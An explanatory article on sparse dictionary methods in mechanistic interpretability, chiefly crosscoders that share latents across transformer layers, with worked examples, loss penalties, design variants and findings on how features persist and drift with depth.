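# Sparse features shared across neural network layers, and whether they can explain causes

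## Why look for features across layers instead of one layer at a time?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. One of its main tools is the sparse dictionary, a large set of learned units, only a few of which are active at any moment. A dictionary translates a network's internal numbers, which mean little to a human reader, into a short list of items such as "this is a US city" or "this is a Polish surname". Most dictionaries cover one layer of a network, but some cover many layers with a single set of units. The best known of these is the crosscoder, a design from the AI company Anthropic. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), introduced it. Researchers want dictionaries that cover many layers because of how information moves through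 a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

### What happens in a forward pass

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one complete run, called a forward pass, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, and the model uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token.

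Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "it" can pick up what the model has worked out about the noun some words earlier. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (the classic one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are entries in the vector. If $x$ is the vector that arrives at a layer, the layer computes

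$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The plus signs mean that the attention and MLP parts each add to the vector instead of replacing it. The vector at any depth is therefore the token's original embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP part so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by their input weights, and "write" to it by adding their output. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. A layer can thus use something written twenty layers earlier without the layers in between having to pass it on.

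The layers run in order during a forward pass, so layer 10 depends on layers 1 to 9 but cannot change what they have already computed in that pass.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A feature here is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent. Looking at individual neurons is not a reliable way to find features, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things and the residual stream has no neurons. Its axes have no special meaning either, since one could rotate them all and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

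Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one explanation for the muddle. Under superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out the faint noise. The researchers trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were dense, but it represented more of them, with some interference, when they were sparse.

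It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as the learned dictionaries meant to improve on them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that close to 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that the result did not much change the overall picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural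 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. These results about MLP neurons weaken the case for learning a dictionary inside MLPs, but we still need some other set of directions for the residual stream.

The standard way to find them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that copies an activation vector $h$ by way of a much wider middle layer, most of which is zero on any given token:

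$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how strongly it activates, and its column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the copy. Many papers call latents "features", but it is safer to distinguish the two, because training produces latents that we only hope correspond to features. This correspondence can fail in odd ways. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead.

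Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, and minimising it pushes them towards zero. The goal is a small L0, the number of latents active on a token, but L0 has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly and the sum is used instead. Some later designs limit L0 directly by keeping only the $k$ largest activations. The constant $\lambda$ weights the second term against the first. A low value gives an accurate reconstruction but uses too many latents to interpret, while a high value uses few latents but loses much of the information in the vector. The reconstruction errors of two dictionaries are therefore hard to compare without their L0 values.

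### From activations to computation

An SAE describes the contents of a vector at one point in the network. It gives no account of how an MLP turned one vector into another. For that purpose Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but its input is the MLP's input and its target is the MLP's output:

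$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

A transcoder is a wide, sparse approximation of an MLP. In a transcoder for the first MLP of GPT-2 small, one latent gets its strongest direct input from the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to respond to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Dunefsky and colleagues also looked at 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. Transcoders were therefore about as interpretable as SAEs, and they make it easier to trace how latents affect each other. The direct effect of an earlier transcoder latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input,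 whereas the effect of one SAE latent on another through an MLP can't be described by a fixed number like this, because the MLP's response changes with the input.

A latent can track US cities without the model using it. To test whether the model does use it, researchers pause the forward pass at some layer, change the activations there, and let the remaining layers run. In an ablation, they set the latent to zero or to its average value. Setting it to zero amounts to subtracting its decoder direction, scaled by its activation, from the activation vector. If the model can then no longer identify which state a city is in, it probably used the latent to do so. In steering, they add a multiple of the decoder direction and check whether the output moves towards the concept. Both techniques rely on the layers running in order, so a change at one layer can affect only later layers and the output.

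### The same feature, thirteen times over

Suppose somebody trains a good SAE on the residual stream at every layer and tries to draw a diagram of what causes what. Since the stream preserves whatever layers write to it, a feature that appears in layer 5 may still be there in layer 30, and each SAE along the way will have its own latent for it.

Lindsey and colleagues work through a small hypothetical case. Features 1 and 2 are present by some layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say with a logical "and", to form feature 3. All three are still in the stream at layer L+4. The latents that per-layer SAEs would need are these:

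| | L | L+1 | L+2 | L+3 | L+4 | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Feature 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Feature 3 | – | – | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

That makes 13 latents for three features. The diagram also needs 14 arrows. Ten of them connect a latent to its copy in the next layer, so they show only that a feature persisted. The other four lead to feature 3, two at each of the two layers that compute it. A better diagram would have three nodes, with an arrow to feature 3 from each of the other two. This is a toy example. In a model with dozens of layers and thousands of active latents, the copies could easily hide the few steps where features are computed.

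A dictionary that covers all the layers from the start matches features across layers during training. The alternative is to train a separate SAE for each layer and match up the duplicates afterwards, which Lindsey and colleagues expect to be difficult in practice because SAE training is partly random. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents reappear when the random seed changes, even with the same data and architecture. A latent in layer 12 may therefore have no clear match in layer 13.

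Features that span layers would also shorten explanations. If a latent reads from layer 1 and has a decoder for every later layer, its contribution at layer 10 might activate another latent there. We could then trace that activation directly back to layer 1, without passing through eight intermediate copies. Lindsey and colleagues hoped to find circuits much shallower than the model itself this way. They also warned that the resulting causal description probably differs from that of the underlying model.

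Transcoders already avoid part of this problem. They describe what an MLP adds to the residual stream, so they don't need a latent for a feature that is already there and that the MLP doesn't add to. But two MLPs contribute to feature 3 in the example, so separate transcoders for them would each still have a latent for it.

### One step of computation, spread over several layers

That split between two MLPs points to a second reason for looking across layers, which concerns how a feature comes about in the first place. Leave attention aside and write $M_1$ and $M_2$ for the MLPs of two consecutive layers. After both, the stream contains

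$$x + M_1(x) + M_2\big(x + M_1(x)\big).$$

The second MLP receives the original $x$ plus the first MLP's output. If that output is small, or lies in directions that barely affect the second MLP, the total is close to $x + M_1(x) + M_2(x)$. Two MLPs side by side, or one MLP with twice as many neurons, would produce the same sum. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe consecutive layers as "almost parallel branches" with one extra connection that lets the earlier layer influence the later one.

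A model can split a one-step computation across layers. For example, some of the neurons that detect US cities could be in layer 8 and the rest in layer 9. This is cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over neurons in several layers, much as ordinary superposition spreads it over neurons in one. It might be natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. A dictionary trained on either layer alone would capture only a weak or muddled version of the feature. Researchers already apply dictionary learning jointly to parallel branches in models that have them, and the argument for crosscoders extends that practice to adjacent layers, which are only nearly parallel.

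The argument shows only that networks could work like this. A feature that grows stronger from layer to layer fits the hypothesis, but as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, it could equally well be that one layer computes the feature and the next amplifies it.

The two reasons also favor different designs. If a feature persists, a latent can read the stream once, at the layer where the feature appears, and write to the layers after it. If layers 8 and 9 build a feature together, the stream doesn't contain the whole feature until layer 9 has finished, which is one reason to compute the latent from both layers, or from all of them. The basic crosscoder computes each latent from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct every layer, including the early ones. This gives a far simpler picture, but the activation that helps reconstruct layer 8 may now depend on what happened in layer 20, even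 though layer 20 can't affect layer 8 in the network itself.

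## How does one dictionary describe several layers at once?

A crosscoder can be pictured as a sparse autoencoder with a longer input, made by joining one token's activation vectors from every layer end to end. For a model with 18 layers and a residual stream with 1,000 entries, the input is a list of 18,000 numbers, which the crosscoder learns to copy through a sparse middle layer. Researchers can also use a crosscoder to compare two models. When a reader of Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* asked how one dictionary could be trained on both, the reply was that, apart from some minor details, it is a sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' vectors joined together. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) defines crosscoders the same way.

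This picture doesn't specify how much weight each layer should get, or how heavily to penalize a latent for writing to several layers at once. The choice of penalty strongly affects what the dictionary learns.

### Reading from every layer and writing to every layer

Lindsey and colleagues call the basic design an acausal crosscoder. Its "layers" can be any points in the network. For example, the crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) covers 17 points before and after the attention and MLP parts of a small story-writing model.

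Before training, the layers need to be put on the same scale. Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth, and Lawson, Farnik and colleagues confirmed this for the models they studied in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). If the vectors in the last layer were ten times as long as those in the first, the same relative error would produce a squared error a hundred times as large, and training would mostly reduce errors in the later layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer separately. A simple way to do this is to divide every vector from a layer by the average length of that layer's vectors.

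Next comes the encoder. Write $h^l$ for the normalised activations at layer $l$. Each layer has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds up what all of them produce before it applies the ReLU:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,h^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

Every layer can contribute evidence for or against a latent, but the latent has a single activation for each token. Separate SAEs for each layer would instead give one activation per layer.

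Each layer also has its own decoder matrix, and all the decoders start from the same $z$:

$$\hat h^{l} = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}.$$

If latent $i$ has an activation of 2, it contributes twice its layer-1 decoder vector to layer 1 and twice its layer-18 decoder vector to layer 18. These vectors can differ in length and direction. A latent that is irrelevant to layer 5 can have a decoder vector of length zero there.

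Training then minimises

$$\sum_{l}\big\|h^{l}-\hat h^{l}\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i z_i \sum_{l}\big\|W^{l}_{\text{dec},i}\big\|_2 ,$$

where $W^{l}_{\text{dec},i}$ is latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $l$. The first term is the reconstruction error, added up over layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors.

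Here is a case small enough to work out by hand, with invented weights. The network has two layers and a residual stream with two entries. On some token the activations are

$$h^1 = (2,\,0), \qquad h^2 = (0.5,\,2).$$

The dictionary has two latents. Latent A has encoder weights $(1, 0)$ for layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ for layer 2, with a bias of $-2$. Latent B has encoder weights $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, with a bias of $-1$. Before the ReLU, their values are

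$$\text{A: } 2 + 2 - 2 = 2, \qquad \text{B: } 0 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.5.$$

The ReLU leaves A at 2 and sets B to 0. Let A's decoder vectors be $(1, 0)$ for layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ for layer 2, with no decoder biases. The reconstructions are then

$$\hat h^1 = (2,\,0), \qquad \hat h^2 = (0,\,2).$$

The reconstruction matches layer 1 exactly but is off by 0.5 in one entry of layer 2, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2 \times (1 + 1) = 0.4$, and the total loss is 0.65.

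Latent A is a single latent, though it points along the first axis in layer 1 and the second axis in layer 2. Each layer contributes 2 and the bias subtracts 2, so neither layer could have activated it alone. Pooling contributions across layers in this way is useful if two layers build a feature together and neither has a clear version of it.

If layer 2 changes to $(0.5, 0)$ and layer 1 stays the same, A's activation falls to 0 and the reconstruction of layer 1 goes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$. This happens even though layer 1 runs before layer 2 and can't depend on it. An SAE trained on layer 1 alone would have given the same reconstruction both times.

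Real crosscoders can also be fairly small. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication: Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, trained one with 3,072 latents on five points in the residual stream of a four-layer model. On an average token, 14 to 17 latents were active. All their training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. However, the share of variance that the crosscoder failed to explain was 3.5 to 4.5 times as high in the last layer as in the first. This measure adjusts for the spread of each layer's activations, so longer vectors in later layers don't by themselves account for the gap. Kissane and colleagues also mention that training crosscoders across layers was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors.

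Even a very low loss wouldn't prove that the latents match the network's features. Tang and colleagues studied an idealised setting in which activations are sums of sparse feature directions. They analysed an approximate reconstruction loss without a sparsity penalty and showed that, when a dictionary has more latents than there are true features, many sets of weights can bring this loss to zero. Some of these solutions recover none of the true features. The result covers SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, so using one dictionary for several layers doesn't remove the problem.

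### What it costs to write to several layers

The simplest SAE penalty is the sum of the activations. However, halving a latent's activation and doubling its decoder vector halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder vector prevents this. A crosscoder latent has a decoder vector for every layer, so the designer has to decide how to combine their lengths.

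Suppose a latent with an activation of 1 writes to four layers, with a decoder vector of length 1 in each. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, adding the lengths gives a penalty of $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. Joining the four vectors into one long vector and using its length, the joint length, gives $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 2$. Lindsey and colleagues used summed lengths in all their experiments, though they acknowledge that the joint length might seem the natural choice.

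Four separate latents, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 4 under either rule. With summed lengths, merging them into one shared latent leaves the penalty at 4, and the only gain is that it frees three places in the dictionary for other features. With the joint length, merging cuts the penalty from 4 to 2. A crosscoder would then have a lower loss than a set of SAEs that reconstructed the activations equally well, just because it had merged some latents. Summed lengths remove this advantage, so the two losses can be compared fairly.

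The rules also treat weak contributions differently. If a latent writes to layer 8 with length 1, also writing to layer 9 with length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty under the summed rule, but only $\sqrt{1.01} - 1$, or about 0.005, under the joint rule. The summed rule therefore tends to remove any contribution that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty, which leaves some latents specific to a few layers. Under the joint rule, a latent that is already strong in one layer can spread to others with almost no added penalty.

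Experiments on pairs of models support this. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that summed lengths encourage latents that belong to only one of the two models, while the joint length doesn't produce them. But Lindsey and colleagues say the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across all layers. They suggest it when researchers don't need layer-specific latents or a comparison with SAEs. The cross-layer transcoder that Barez and colleagues describe also uses the joint length.

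Summing doubles the penalty on a latent that two models share, but the latent also reduces the error in both models, so sharing doesn't put it at a disadvantage overall. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, the net benefit is twice that of a latent exclusive to one model. When the dictionary is too small to hold every useful latent, training should therefore favor shared latents, and an exclusive latent has to be active more often to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this explains why, in real models, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones and many responded to seemingly unrelated things.

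They tested the idea on synthetic activations with known features. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive latents were again more active than the shared ones. The difference disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 features. Dictionaries for real language models are far too small to hold every feature, so the first result is the relevant one. These tests compared models rather than layers, but the loss has the same form in both cases, so it probably has a similar effect on latents that belong to a single layer.

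Several newer crosscoders avoid the choice by dropping the penalty. They use BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in a batch of tokens. This fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number vary between tokens. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) set the average at 64 for crosscoders with 16,384 latents and eight layers. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model and found that BatchTopK substantially reduced the problems caused by the older penalty. However, the loss no longer includes the lengths of the decoder vectors, so nothing in it discourages a latent from writing weakly to many layers.

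### Which layers a latent may use

Nothing in the equations requires every latent to use every layer. Fixing some of the encoder or decoder weights at zero gives a whole family of designs, with SAEs and transcoders as the simplest members. Lindsey and colleagues tried several others:

| Design | What each latent reads | What each latent reconstructs | Can a later layer affect the reconstruction of an earlier one? |
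|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers | Yes |
| Windowed | A few neighbouring layers | The same few layers | Yes, within the window |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | No |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | No |
| Pre/post-MLP | The residual stream before an MLP | That same stream and the MLP's output | No |

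A weakly causal latent helps reconstruct the layer it reads, as an SAE latent does, and also the layers after it. A strictly causal latent has to predict what the network computes only after the point it reads, so copying its input doesn't help. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the strictly causal design can't capture what attention computes. As one workaround, they considered recording the attention pattern on a given prompt and holding it fixed, so that the dictionary only has to account for the MLPs.

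The pre/post-MLP design is a transcoder that also has to reconstruct its own input, so each latent has one decoder vector for the MLP's input and another for its output. A latent represents something the MLP has newly computed if its output vector is long and its input vector is very short, and something already present in the input if both are long.

The meaning of "causal" isn't quite standard. Barez and colleagues use it for any crosscoder that reads only from the current layer and earlier ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses it for a design that generalises the transcoder by predicting later layers from earlier ones. In both cases, it refers only to the order of reading and writing. A latent that reads layer 3 and helps to reconstruct layer 10 may predict layer 10 well even if the network uses nothing like that latent to compute layer 10.

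### When is it the same feature?

A dictionary for several layers needs a rule for when activity in layer 5 and layer 15 counts as the same feature. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, Yun and colleagues (2021) were the first to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance. They fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all layers of BERT, an early language model. Each unit had a single direction shared by all layers, so activity in different layers counted as the same feature only if it pointed the same way.

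The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues applies this same-direction test with an autoencoder. They treat each layer's vector as a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens and 12 layers give 12,000 examples, all passed through the same encoder and decoder. Training takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same tokens. Each latent has its own activation at every layer, so one can see it become active at layer 4 on a particular token and inactive by layer 9. A crosscoder latent has only one activation per token. Its decoder vectors vary in length across layers, but those lengths are the same for every token.

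Lawson and colleagues first tried joined vectors, as in a crosscoder, but gave them up partly because they couldn't plot activations across layers. They also doubted that it made sense to encode all the layers together. An early-layer vector probably represents mostly the token and its position, while a late-layer vector at the same token may represent complex properties of the surrounding text.

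Crosscoders instead use a same-inputs test, which counts a feature as the same if it is active on the same tokens, whatever its direction in each layer. Latent A in the two-layer example passes this test, but a multi-layer SAE would need two latents to cover it. This flexibility matters because Lindsey and colleagues found that directions often drift from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to allow for drift by first applying the tuned lens, a learned transformation that brings each layer's vectors closer to the final layer's basis. But the tuned lens applies the same transformation to every feature in a layer, whereas a crosscoder can change the direction of each latent separately.

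Either test can lead a dictionary to merge features that should be separate. A network might use one direction for US cities in layer 3 and for something unrelated in layer 20, and a dictionary with fixed directions would assign both to the same latent. The same-inputs test can merge a cause with its effect, which is more worrying for causal explanations. Suppose "Tower" always follows "Eiffel" in some dataset. An early-layer feature for the token "Eiffel" and a late-layer feature for predicting "Tower" would then be active on exactly the same tokens. A crosscoder could describe both with one latent that has unrelated directions in the early and late layers, without increasing its loss.

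One can also train a separate dictionary for each layer and match their latents afterwards. Demou and colleagues cite one such method, by Balagansky and colleagues (2025). Because each dictionary is trained only on its own layer, later layers can't influence the latents of earlier ones. However, the matching is limited to the latents that the separate training runs found.

### Is sharing worth the compute?

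Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 18-layer model. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers, and a separate SAE on each layer with the same $\lambda$. For each compute budget, they tried different dictionary sizes and training lengths and picked the best size.

The crosscoder had a much lower loss with the same total number of latents. One shared latent can replace near-copies in many layers, which frees latents for other features. In his rough notes on the work, *Crosscoder*, Tom Pollak estimates the advantage at about eightfold per latent.

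But each crosscoder latent takes more compute to train. It needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers, or 36 in all, while an SAE latent needs two. The compute that trains a crosscoder with 10,000 latents could instead train 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in all. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. This fits Pollak's figure fairly well. With an eighth as many latents, each needing 18 times the compute, the crosscoder would need 2.25 times as much compute in total if the training runs were equally long.

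The crosscoder looks far better when we count the latents needed to describe the whole model on a given token, which for the SAEs means adding up the active latents in all 18 layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that the crosscoder needed far fewer at a given reconstruction error, and according to Pollak's notes, its L0 is 15 to 40 times lower. Some of this difference comes from the counting method, since a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. Counting this way is fair if the aim is a short description of the whole network, but it doesn't show that the crosscoder describes any single layer better.

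Demou and colleagues compared standard crosscoders with separate SAEs on eight layers of each of four small models, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations better every time. On Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder's squared error was 3.29, against 1.58 for the SAEs. However, each SAE seems to have had as many latents as the whole crosscoder, which would give the SAEs eight times as many in total. The comparison would then be closer to one at equal compute, where Lindsey and colleagues also found that SAEs did better.

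To save compute, each latent can be limited to a window of a few neighbouring layers. When Lindsey and colleagues widened this window from one layer to all 18, the loss moved in a fairly straight line from that of the separate SAEs to that of the full crosscoder. A small window therefore didn't give nearly the full gain, as it would have if most of the benefit came from merging copies in adjacent layers. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder that took the same compute to train.

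Without access to later layers, the weakly causal crosscoder needed a dictionary three to four times as large as the acausal one to perform equally well. This is probably because each of its latents reads only one layer, so it can't combine evidence from several layers or help reconstruct earlier ones. But if the latents are spread evenly over 18 layers, each needs only one encoder vector and on average 9.5 decoder vectors, which takes about 30% as much compute as an acausal latent. The larger dictionary therefore needs roughly the same total compute, and Lindsey and colleagues found the weakly causal version slightly more efficient than the acausal one and slightly less efficient than separate SAEs.

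These figures come from a simple implementation that runs the decoder for every latent, including the great majority that are inactive. Skipping the inactive ones would greatly reduce the compute needed for decoding. The weakly causal design would benefit most, because nearly all its weights are in the decoder, and Lindsey and colleagues think it might then be more compute-efficient than even separate SAEs.

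## What shared structure do these dictionaries find?

The crosscoder's low loss per latent suggests that the layers have a lot in common. The decoder vectors give more detail. Lindsey and colleagues looked at how the vectors' length and direction change with depth in the 18-layer crosscoder.

### Most latents peak at one layer

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the lengths, or norms, of the decoder vectors for 50 random latents, with each latent's highest norm set to 1. Most latents peak at a particular layer and weaken on both sides of it. Sometimes the norm drops suddenly, which suggests that only a few layers represent the feature. More often it falls gradually, and many latents keep a sizeable norm across most or all of the 18 layers. This variation in how many layers a latent spans would explain why widening the crosscoder's window brought steady gains rather than one big one. They also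 report, from informal inspection, that latents peaking in a given layer resemble those of an SAE trained on that layer.

A feature's decoder norm can fall in later layers even if the network isn't erasing the feature, because the crosscoder works on normalised activations and the vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature into the stream, no later layer changes it, and the average vector doubles in length by layer 15. The feature's decoder norm at layer 15 will be half its value at layer 5. So a slow decline after the peak is roughly what we would expect if the feature simply persisted, while a flat profile would mean that later layers kept adding to it. Normalisation can't explain a rise before the peak, because it makes the norm fall with depth.

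The profiles describe what a latent writes, and Demou and colleagues found that norms are a poor guide to which layers the latent depends on. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that reconstruction got worse with depth in every crosscoder trained for that work, so the profiles may also be less reliable in later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, which gives each latent a profile of 30 norms, one per layer. They approximated these profiles as sums of four typical patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered the late layers of all three. The other two covered the middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger models. If this very preliminary result holds up, models of different sizes have similar kinds of features in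 their early and late layers, and larger models develop new kinds in their middle layers.

### Directions drift with depth

Lindsey and colleagues picked three latents to illustrate how decoder directions behave:

- One turns gradually, over about as many layers as its norm takes to fade.
- One points in nearly the same direction in all the layers where it has an appreciable norm.
- One stays strong throughout the model, but its direction changes rapidly from layer to layer.

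A sample of 36 random latents varied a great deal. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm was high.

"More stable than chance" is a weak standard here. Stability is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Two random vectors with 1,000 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so a pair at 0.2 would be far above chance but still point in quite different directions.

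The drift in a feature's direction means that later layers must write something new whenever the feature is present. If the residual stream only carried the feature forward, the feature's direction wouldn't change, because attention and the MLPs add to the stream without rotating what is already there. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the network isn't passively relaying these features through the residual connections.

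It is less clear whether the later layers write the same feature in a new direction or a different feature that is active on the same tokens, like the prediction "Tower" after "Eiffel". A crosscoder could represent both features with one latent, because its training doesn't favor separating them. The third pattern, with a strong norm and a fast-changing direction, fits a chain of distinct features about as well as it fits one feature that the network keeps rewriting.

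### What a single MLP adds

The pre/post-MLP crosscoder, which reconstructs both an MLP's input and its output, gives a closer view of one step. Lindsey and colleagues compared each latent's decoder norms in the two places and found three distinct clusters:

| Cluster | Norm before the MLP | Norm in the MLP's output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present before | High | Near zero | The MLP adds nothing to this feature |
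| Shared | Substantial | Substantial | The feature is already there, and the MLP also writes something when it is active |
| Newly computed | Near zero | High | The MLP creates the feature from others |

Because the encoder reads only the MLP's input, we can trace where a newly computed latent comes from, as with a transcoder. One such latent responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest inputs responds to a single such word in certain contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw MLPs combine specific cases into a more abstract concept in this way, but they didn't measure how common it is.

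The gaps between the clusters may partly result from the training penalty. The penalty sums decoder lengths, which favours latents that belong to only one side, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found when comparing models. If an MLP adds only slightly to a feature, the penalty can push that small contribution to zero and move the latent into the "present before" cluster. The network itself could have a smoother range of cases.

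For the shared cluster, Lindsey and colleagues took latents with between 30% and 70% of their relative decoder norm in the MLP's output and compared their directions before and after the MLP. The directions agreed only weakly on average, and the agreement varied widely. They interpret this as MLPs relaying many features along a different axis without changing them nonlinearly. The design gives some support for the lack of nonlinear change. A single activation scales both decoder vectors, so a latent fits both places well only if the MLP's contribution grows roughly in proportion to the existing feature.

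This kind of relaying would make a feature's direction drift. Suppose a feature has length 1 along some direction and an MLP adds a copy of length 0.75 at right angles to it. The feature now has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ and has turned by about 37 degrees, so its cosine similarity with the original direction is 0.8. After five such steps, each along a new axis, the similarity is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, even though no layer has removed anything.

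There is some independent evidence that MLPs do linear work like this. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Some of the transcoders have an extra linear path straight from the MLP's input to its output, which can handle rotations without using up latents. This path improved reconstruction at a given L0, as we would expect if MLPs relay many features linearly. However, it also adds parameters, which would improve reconstruction in any case.

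### On one token, a fixed direction rarely lasts

The multi-layer SAE, unlike a crosscoder, can show at which layers a latent is active on a particular token. Lawson and colleagues expected its latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information.

To measure this, they treated a latent's activations across layers as a distribution. If $z_j(t,\ell)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then layer $\ell$ gets the weight

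$$p(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(t,\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(t,\ell')}.$$

The variance of the layer number under these weights measures how widely a latent's activity is spread across layers. A latent that is active only in layer 4 has a variance of 0, and one that is equally active in layers 4, 5 and 6 has a variance of 2/3. A higher variance doesn't always mean that more layers are involved, since equal activity in just layers 0 and 5 gives 6.25.

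Lawson and colleagues ran the analysis on 10 million tokens, mostly with models from the Pythia family. Over the whole dataset, a typical latent's activity was spread widely across layers, with a variance between 54% and 88% of that for all latents pooled. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the same latent's variance over the dataset. A latent might be active at layer 3 on one token and layer 9 on another, often with no activity at other layers on either token. They also counted the layers in which each latent was active on more than 0.1% of tokens, but the count isn't reliable because it depended strongly on that threshold.

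This differs from the crosscoder, in which many latents span most of the model, but drift can account for much of the difference. A multi-layer SAE latent has one fixed direction, so it stops matching a feature once the feature has turned far enough, whereas a crosscoder latent can change direction with the feature. The multi-layer SAE also keeps only the 32 largest latents at each layer, so a feature that weakens a little relative to others can drop out.

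When Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to correct for drift, latents stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall results were similar. However, Lindsey and colleagues saw drift that differs from feature to feature, which the tuned lens can't correct.

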